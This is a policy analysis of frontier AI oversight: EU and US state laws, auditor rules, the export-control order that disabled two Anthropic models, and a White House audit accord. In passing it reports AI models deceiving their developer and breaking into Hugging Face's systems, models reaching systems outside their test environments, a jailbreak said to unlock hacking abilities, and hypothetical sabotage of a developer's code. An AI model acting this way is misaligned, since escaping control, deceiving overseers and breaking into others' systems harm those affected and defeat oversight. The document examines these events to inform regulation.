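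AI is easier to restrict than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can often switch customers back to an older model within hours, while an airline cannot quickly replace a grounded fleet. Some customers will lose features they rely on, and a hospital may need notice, but the disruption from a short pause should usually be bearable.

Limits on an AI model's functions are harder to enforce than limits on which roads a driverless car may use. A car can detect whether it is on a freeway, but a filter cannot always distinguish a student's chemistry question from a poisoner's, and users can disguise their requests or split them up. Removing the model's access to a tool is more reliable than filtering requests. As long as the barrier holds, a model with no internet connection cannot directly attack a distant computer, even if a user persuades it to try.

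A limit on users reduces only some risks. Suppose one user in ten million would use a model to cause a disaster. Cutting users from 100 million to one million would reduce the expected number of such people from ten to 0.1, if those who remained were a random sample. But people planning an attack may try harder than others to keep their access, so the regulator would need to check who the remaining users are. The limit would not reduce the risk of a model sabotaging its developer's own code.

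For that, the regulator would have to restrict internal use. It might bar a model from editing training code or safety monitors, or require human review of any such edits. Since outsiders cannot see internal use, the regulator would need records of which models ran and what they had permission to change, and inspectors to check that the records were complete.

An AI regulator could adapt California's operational design domain by requiring developers to declare in advance the users, tools, tasks and degree of independence that their safety evidence covers. It could then remove one item from the list without writing a new rule in the middle of a crisis. It could also follow the procedure in the Cruise case, issuing an immediate order with written reasons and holding a prompt hearing while the restriction remains in force.

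### Why released weights cannot be recalled

None of these restrictions works well once a developer has published a model's weights. The FAA could ground the MAX because each plane had a registration number and a known operator, and needed an airport. Waymo controls its own cars, so it can update their software or take them off the road. Its June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

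By contrast, anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them on private hardware without telling the developer. No register shows where the copies are, and the developer cannot force their owners to install an update. Users can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, often at little cost, so safeguards built into the weights cannot reliably replace control over access.

A regulator could still order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. That would stop many casual users and most law-abiding businesses, which may be worthwhile if the danger grows with the number of users. It would do little against a determined attacker who already had a copy, or against websites in countries that ignored the order.

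The regulator therefore has to act before the weights are published. It could require developers to offer a model only through their own servers for several months first, so that dangerous faults can appear while the regulator can still restrict the model. The delay would postpone the benefits of published weights, which let outside researchers study a model closely and small companies adapt it cheaply. Thieves could also release the weights, so a regulator that wants to be able to withdraw a model later must make sure that the developer can keep them secure.

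## Laws already enacted for frontier AI: the European Union, California, New York and Illinois

The European Union and three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. All four laws require developers to report serious incidents and to set out how they manage severe risks. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit, and only the EU has an authority that can tell a developer to withdraw a model.

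New York and Illinois took most of their definitions and duties from California's SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a large developer could hardly avoid all three. The state entries in this table come mainly from a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

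| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | External evaluators, with exceptions | Not required | Not required | Yearly audit |
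| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU's reporting deadlines and its rule on external evaluators come from a code that developers may choose to sign. The states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

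### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from the high-risk systems that may need a notified body's certificate. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could seriously harm health, safety, security, rights or society on a scale that affects the whole European market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage.

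Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days and the states' threshold in about 116. The computation used in training is easy to measure and to predict beforehand, but it is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained on a larger one's answers can be nearly as capable. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model is an exception, while SB 53 and the Illinois law rely on a fixed number.

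Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can show compliance by signing and following the Code, but those that don't sign must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

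Under that chapter, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, for each new model, a report on the model's risks and the reasons for releasing it. The developer publishes at most summaries of these documents. Every signatory must consider biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer decides how much of each risk is acceptable but must justify that decision to the AI Office.

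The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test a model before release, with two exceptions. A developer can skip them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. The second exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from delaying releases, as a similar shortage delayed medical devices in Europe, but it also means that models may be released without external testing when evaluators are scarce.

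The deadline for a first incident report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Unlike a company under the SEC's rule on cyber attacks, the developer therefore can't gain time by putting off a decision about how serious the incident is.

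Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so it may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer binding commitments.

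A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or 200 times the highest fine in Illinois for a single repeat violation. However, the procedure could be much slower than the one California used against Cruise, whose suspension took effect immediately.

The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act could fail to cover a model that a developer uses only internally, because the duties mostly depend on placing a model on the European market.

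### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The states took a different approach to defining material risk. Under SB 53, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

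- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere. New York and Illinois use the same numbers.

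The thresholds specify how severe the harm must be, but "foreseeable and material" does not specify how likely it must be. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing one that kills 60. The expected number of deaths is 4 for the first model and 0.06 for the second, but only the second could count as a catastrophic risk. The *Basic* test, which weighs probability against magnitude, would rank the first model as the greater risk.

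The single-incident requirement also excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model helped 2,000 fraudsters steal $1 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. Legislators had a reason to keep the category narrow, since other laws already cover fraud and a broad definition would produce the flood of trivial disclosures that the Supreme Court feared in *TSC*. A regulator that wanted to cover accumulated harm could set a separate threshold for total losses over a year.

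The rules on incidents are even narrower, which is a more serious weakness. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A spy could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without triggering a report to the state. The EU's Code, by contrast, treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a good test of the state definition. It apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it would be reportable only if the models had used deception against OpenAI to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the incident met any of these conditions. A regulator that wants to learn from near misses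 would need a definition that clearly covers an AI model breaking into another company's computers.

### Promises that become binding

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. Most of the other duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This threshold exempts small firms, but it could also exempt a start-up that has raised billions from investors and has almost no revenue.

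A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. When it releases a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These confidential summaries give California some information about models that the EU's rules may not cover.

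The law lists the subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them, so a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. For example, a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise not to release a model that helps novices make a biological weapon.

A separate rule bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. It resembles Rule 10b-5, but it applies even when nobody is buying or selling shares. The state's attorney general would still have to find out that a statement was false. The most likely source of that information is staff responsible for critical safety incidents, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation or a serious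 danger.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. The deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must register with the state every two years. The law also created an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers and publish yearly reports.

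Illinois also has a register. From 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement giving the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. More usefully, Illinois charges large developers the cost of running the scheme, so the agency may depend less on the state's general budget.

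### The Illinois audit

The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. California legislators considered a similar duty for SB 53, starting in 2030, but dropped it before the final vote.

The developer chooses its auditor and pays the fee. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models, but does not need a licence or the state's approval. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules would not have stopped the auditors in Gujarat, who were lenient because they wanted to be hired again. The law also sets no limit on how long a developer can keep the same auditor and does not expressly bar the auditor from selling the developer other services.

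The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and to have a senior committee review the results before release. The auditor would check that the tests took place, that the committee saw the results before release, and that the published summary matches the results. The auditor would also assess whether the people in charge of safety had enough authority, but would not have to decide whether the tests were adequate or the model was safe.

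The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the developer may require it to work on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. Some security is sensible, because an auditor's laptop would be an attractive target for spies. However, the PCAOB inspects audits mainly by reading the auditor's files, and an auditor who could not keep notes would have little to show an inspector. Illinois does not have inspectors of this kind yet. A future regulator could require auditors to keep complete files in a secure room at the developer's offices.

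Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get a redacted copy, and the law gives them no express right to the full one. This is strange, since the agency can already receive confidential reports about internal use. A regulator that sees only the redacted copy can hardly judge whether the developer has removed too much.

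It is unclear who will do the audits that Illinois requires. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) objected that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Latham & Watkins expect few candidates at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

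Cost is another obstacle. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the non-profit evaluator METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI provided this access for free, and the model METR used belonged to the same family as those in the attack. An auditor that needs such a gift is not fully independent, even if the gift has no conditions. The penalties also look small next to such costs. A developer that skips its first Illinois audit risks a fine of at most $1 million, and a thorough audit could cost more.

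### Regulatory markets

California has tried to create the profession of independent AI verifiers that Illinois lacks. Its law on independent verification organizations, SB 813, grew out of the idea of regulatory markets, which legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

Under their plan, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods will produce it. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators. The regulators write and enforce the detailed rules, and compete for clients by finding cheaper or better ways to reach the government's target. The government measures the results and withdraws licences from regulators that fail.

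Private verifiers are attractive because they can pay for scarce experts and change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The main objection is that they may compete for developers' business by being lenient. Suppose a strict verifier charges $3 million and blocks one release in five, while a lenient one charges the same and blocks one in fifty. If a blocked release costs the developer $100 million, its expected cost is $23 million with the strict verifier, or $20 million if that verifier charges nothing, compared with $5 million with the lenient one.

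Hadfield and Clark reply that the government supervises the verifiers, and that a lenient one could lose its licence and all its clients. This deters leniency only if the government catches it often enough. If a verifier earns an extra $5 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $50 million, leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 10% a year.

A government could probably manage that for driverless cars, where it can compare crash rates. Catastrophic risks would be much harder, because a lenient verifier and a strict one may both go ten years without a disaster. Registration did not stop banks from shopping for credit ratings, and designation did not keep lenient certifiers out of the European market for medical devices. The reply therefore works only if the government checks the verifiers' work directly, for instance with back-checks like Gujarat's.

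### How SB 813 became voluntary

The first AI version of SB 813, in 2025, came close to the original idea but did not make certification compulsory. California's attorney general would have designated private regulators for three years at a time to certify models and applications. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a certificate would have given the developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Either version would have given private regulators more reason to be lenient, because developers could have bought legal protection from whichever regulator was easiest to satisfy.

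As it stood in January 2026, the bill would have set up a state commission to choose the verifiers. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. Under a later draft, the commission would also have published minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

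Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission and no presumption in the developer's favour. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verification organizations and the procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider each applicant's expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Verifiers may charge market rates if the fee does not depend on the result.

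No developer has to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to one of the standards the agency identifies is relevant but not conclusive. This is a sensible compromise, because a careful developer gets some credit for the audit and a court can still ask whether the auditor did a good job. But that credit may not be enough to persuade a developer to pay for a strict audit.

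### A register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law without first registering with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes several of the independence rules that apply to financial auditors:

- An auditor may not audit a system that it helped to design or run.
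- Someone who had a significant role in the work under audit may not join the audit team for 12 months after leaving the developer.
- Auditors may not discuss a job with the client while they are working on its audit. An earlier draft would have stopped them from joining the client for a year afterwards.
- The audit report must describe its own limitations, including any evidence that the auditor could not obtain.

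To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications and a description of its services and methods, but does not have to pass an exam or an inspection. The register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors on it, though customers may ignore the notice. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. The audit report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

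Licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and reporting by following their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them. This could bring experienced firms into the market quickly. But following accounting standards does not show that anyone on the team can judge a model's ability to write malicious software, and the accountancy board has no obvious expertise in this.

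California will therefore register auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them, while Illinois will require audits but have no register of auditors. Illinois audits also begin a year before California's register becomes compulsory. The states could help each other if Illinois accepted a California designation as evidence of an auditor's competence. Virginia may eventually go further and license AI auditors. This year it ordered a study of how to do so, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

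### The first year of disclosure

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and is the only one of the three state laws whose main duties already apply. It has given some voluntary promises legal force. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. Readers must compare the two to see which promises the state can enforce, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk should apply to both.

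SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. That should prevent some of the unannounced changes that Zhu found. But the developer does not have to list each change, so it could give a general reason, such as better testing methods, and leave readers to work out which commitments it had removed.

The most useful information may be in the confidential reports. The public will learn about reported incidents through yearly summaries that leave out the companies' names, starting in 2027 in California and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may also have to remove a lot of detail so that readers can't identify the companies.

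There is little public record of enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, so the Midas Project could not take the dispute to court.

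This dispute was possible only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific framework, which let an outsider compare its commitments with the release and find a possible breach within days. But the case also gives developers a reason to make their next frameworks vaguer. A regulator could reduce that incentive by writing some minimum commitments itself and settling disputes about what a framework means.

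Developers have so far been more willing to challenge a related California law than SB 53. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires AI companies to publish information about their training data, arguing that it compelled speech and took trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. SB 53 could face a similar challenge, based on *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California's best defence is probably that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and describe them in its own words.

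### Whether disclosure, registration and audit are feasible

In 2024, before any of these rules applied, Guha and colleagues argued that disclosure, registration and audit might each be infeasible for AI. An agency might lack the expertise to verify what developers disclose. A register of models would need a workable definition of what to register, and would go out of date as developers modified their models. Auditors would have no agreed standards, and a poor audit could give false reassurance. Guha and colleagues also warned that even a workable rule could fail to reduce the harm it was meant to address.

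The new laws show that large developers can publish frameworks and risk summaries without great difficulty, but they do not resolve the objection about verification. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of internal risks, but SB 53 does not give the office inspectors to check them against developers' records. The allegation against OpenAI came from a private group that had read public documents.

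New York and Illinois made registration feasible by registering companies rather than models, so new training runs do not make the registers outdated. The registers are useful for finding out who owns a developer and whom to call in an emergency, but the Illinois register contains nothing about what a company's models can do.

Illinois dealt with the audit problem in a similar way. An auditor can compare a developer's conduct with its own written rules even if there is no agreed standard for a safe model. Such an audit can be useful because a developer under commercial pressure may well skip a test that it promised to run. However, customers may take a clean report to mean that the model is safe, as patients could have done with PIP's certificate.

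Guha and colleagues were too pessimistic about whether governments could introduce these tools, but their warning that workable rules might not address the harm looks accurate. The laws leave the hardest technical questions to developers. Better tests would help, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build. Until evaluations improve, a regulator could at least have an independent expert review whether each framework is strict enough, and publish the expert's reasons.

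### California's proposal to assign evaluators

California legislators are trying to fill some of these gaps. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the bill would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. These threats include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

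The state would assign evaluators to oversee large developers, so developers could no longer shop for a lenient auditor. California's Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, a power that none of the three state laws now provides. The office would need far more technical staff to use that power well, or it would depend on the assigned evaluators to tell it when to act.

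SB 27, a second bill from the same day, would go further. Developers would have to report every month how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. The state could limit the share used for frontier research, or delay the internal use of models that automate that research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorsed both bills but called SB 27 much more aggressive, and wrote that fear of poor implementation would have ruled out supporting it a year earlier.

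The computing reports would be easier to check than most safety claims, because a verifier could compare them with records of the chips a developer owns or rents and the electricity those chips use. Deciding which research counts as reducing risk would be harder. The same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and developers would have a reason to label as much research as possible as safety work.

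## US oversight without a statute: the Fable 5 order, the White House accord and evaluators inside the labs

No US federal statute clearly allows officials to withdraw a frontier model because it is unsafe, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control laws to make Anthropic switch off its two newest models. In September the White House persuaded six companies to promise outside audits, and over the next two months Anthropic and OpenAI announced that independent evaluators would work inside their organisations. These arrangements took weeks to set up, but those involved could drop most of them just as quickly.

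### How export controls shut down Fable 5

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review that gave the government up to a month to vet the most advanced models before release, Newsday reported. The review gave officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Ten days later the Commerce Department found another way to stop two models Anthropic had launched days earlier. These were Claude Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5, which focused on cybersecurity. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the requirement covered citizens of allied countries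 and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. Late that evening it disabled both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises press reports that an American company had warned senior officials. Researchers had apparently managed to unlock the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

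The letter gave no details of the method, according to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026). Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models had them too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted that the government did not at first publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Outsiders therefore had no way to judge who was right.

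### The legal basis and the right of appeal

Commerce can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has used these letters fairly regularly for computer chips bound for China. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
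- A section of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither ground fitted the case well. An earlier rule had covered model weights, but Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. Most of Anthropic's customers use the model over the internet and never receive a copy, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce had advised companies that this kind of remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department had none. The second ground concerns particular countries' spies, but the order applied to every foreigner.

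Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That worry was weak support for a worldwide ban. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called the use of export law unprecedented.

Export law offers little chance of a quick appeal. A company can generally ask a senior Commerce official to reconsider, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime. The 2018 Act also exempts most export decisions from the statute that people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued anyway, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order within weeks, so the court may never decide whether it had.

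### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Until then, the order had also kept Anthropic's foreign engineers away from the models whose safeguards were in dispute. Anthropic said that the government had approved the model's use by a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the more powerful model, came back first.

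On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, which ended the standoff after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 the next day. The one change RANE (2026) reported was that an older model, Opus 4.8, would take over some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. Anthropic had probably made its filters more cautious, which would make Fable 5 somewhat less useful to ordinary programmers.

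According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, and informal negotiations had ended both restrictions by late July. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed developer, probably OpenAI, that announced a limited release on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic. The developer had previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" and apparently agreed to it without being ordered to.

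California's suspension of Cruise was just as sudden, but the procedure was very different:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cruise's driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export law, in a new use | Permit rules written for driverless cars |
| Reasons | In a private letter, with few details | In a published order |
| Use still allowed | By Americans, though Anthropic could not separate them | Testing with a safety driver |
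| Challenge | Appeal within the department, or a lawsuit | Hearing within 21 days of a request |
| Way back | Negotiation | Evidence that the company had fixed the problems |

The order showed that the government can get a model off the market within hours if the model runs on the developer's servers. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, a quick halt was reasonable. But export law restricts who may use a technology, and the danger did not depend on the user's nationality. An American criminal with the same jailbreak could have done the same damage, and the order would have left that person free to use Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality. The order also did not restrict what Anthropic's American staff did with the models internally.

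The secrecy also made the government's motives hard to judge. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that officials were singling the company out. Published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could announce technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Congress is now considering bills that would create such a power.

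The voluntary review had a similar problem. The framework officials were using to review frontier models was still confidential on 9 September, when a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (ARI, 2026). A developer that has seen the framework can prepare for a review, but customers cannot tell what it means that a model has been reviewed.

### What six companies promised the White House

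On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached systems outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that companies should set up:

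1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

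Large companies organise their financial reporting in much the same way, but under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the board's committee also hires the auditor and sets the fee. The accord asks each company to "partner with" an auditor (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*) and has the committee receive the reports. The executives who want to launch a model could therefore choose who checks it. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings also go to the board, not to the government or the public.

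The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs, and agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
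| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The timetable oddly requires each company to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. The companies also write those standards, so a developer could set one it already meets, and its auditor could then truthfully report that the controls were working as intended. It would make more sense to publish the standards first and let the auditor comment on whether they are strict enough.

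The commitment sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company that signs a contract on 31 December has met it, even if the auditor starts work the following summer. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This saves time but also makes it easier for the companies to agree on a modest interpretation of their promises.

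### What happens if a company does not comply

A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. In October the task force told the labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord gives it no way to act on that warning.

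*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord leaves room for later laws or regulations.

A company that broke its promise could still face legal action under other laws. Anthropic is now a listed company, and investors could sue if it told them that an auditor had checked its controls when none had. California could act under SB 53 if a developer made a false statement about catastrophic risk. But these laws punish deception, so a company that openly abandoned the accord would probably be safe from them.

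The Fable 5 order also makes the accord somewhat less voluntary than it looks. Any company thinking of skipping its audit knows that the Commerce Department has already shut down a rival's models without warning. That may be enough to make all six companies hire an auditor by the deadline. But fear of a shutdown is a poor way to ensure good audits, because the companies cannot tell which failures would provoke the government, and a company on good terms with the White House might expect more leniency.

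### Nobody accredits the auditors

Avani Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might invite specialists to search its records for months, while the other might hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow list of tests and publish the favourable result.

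Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit if the White House required accreditation. But the objection is sound. Illinois at least requires its auditors to show competence and bars fees that depend on the result, whereas the accord requires only that the auditor be independent.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties before they start, published methods and an independent review of their work. Their reports would state what they examined and what they left out. Like Latham & Watkins, Desai doubts that either model testers or traditional auditors are automatically qualified for the whole job.

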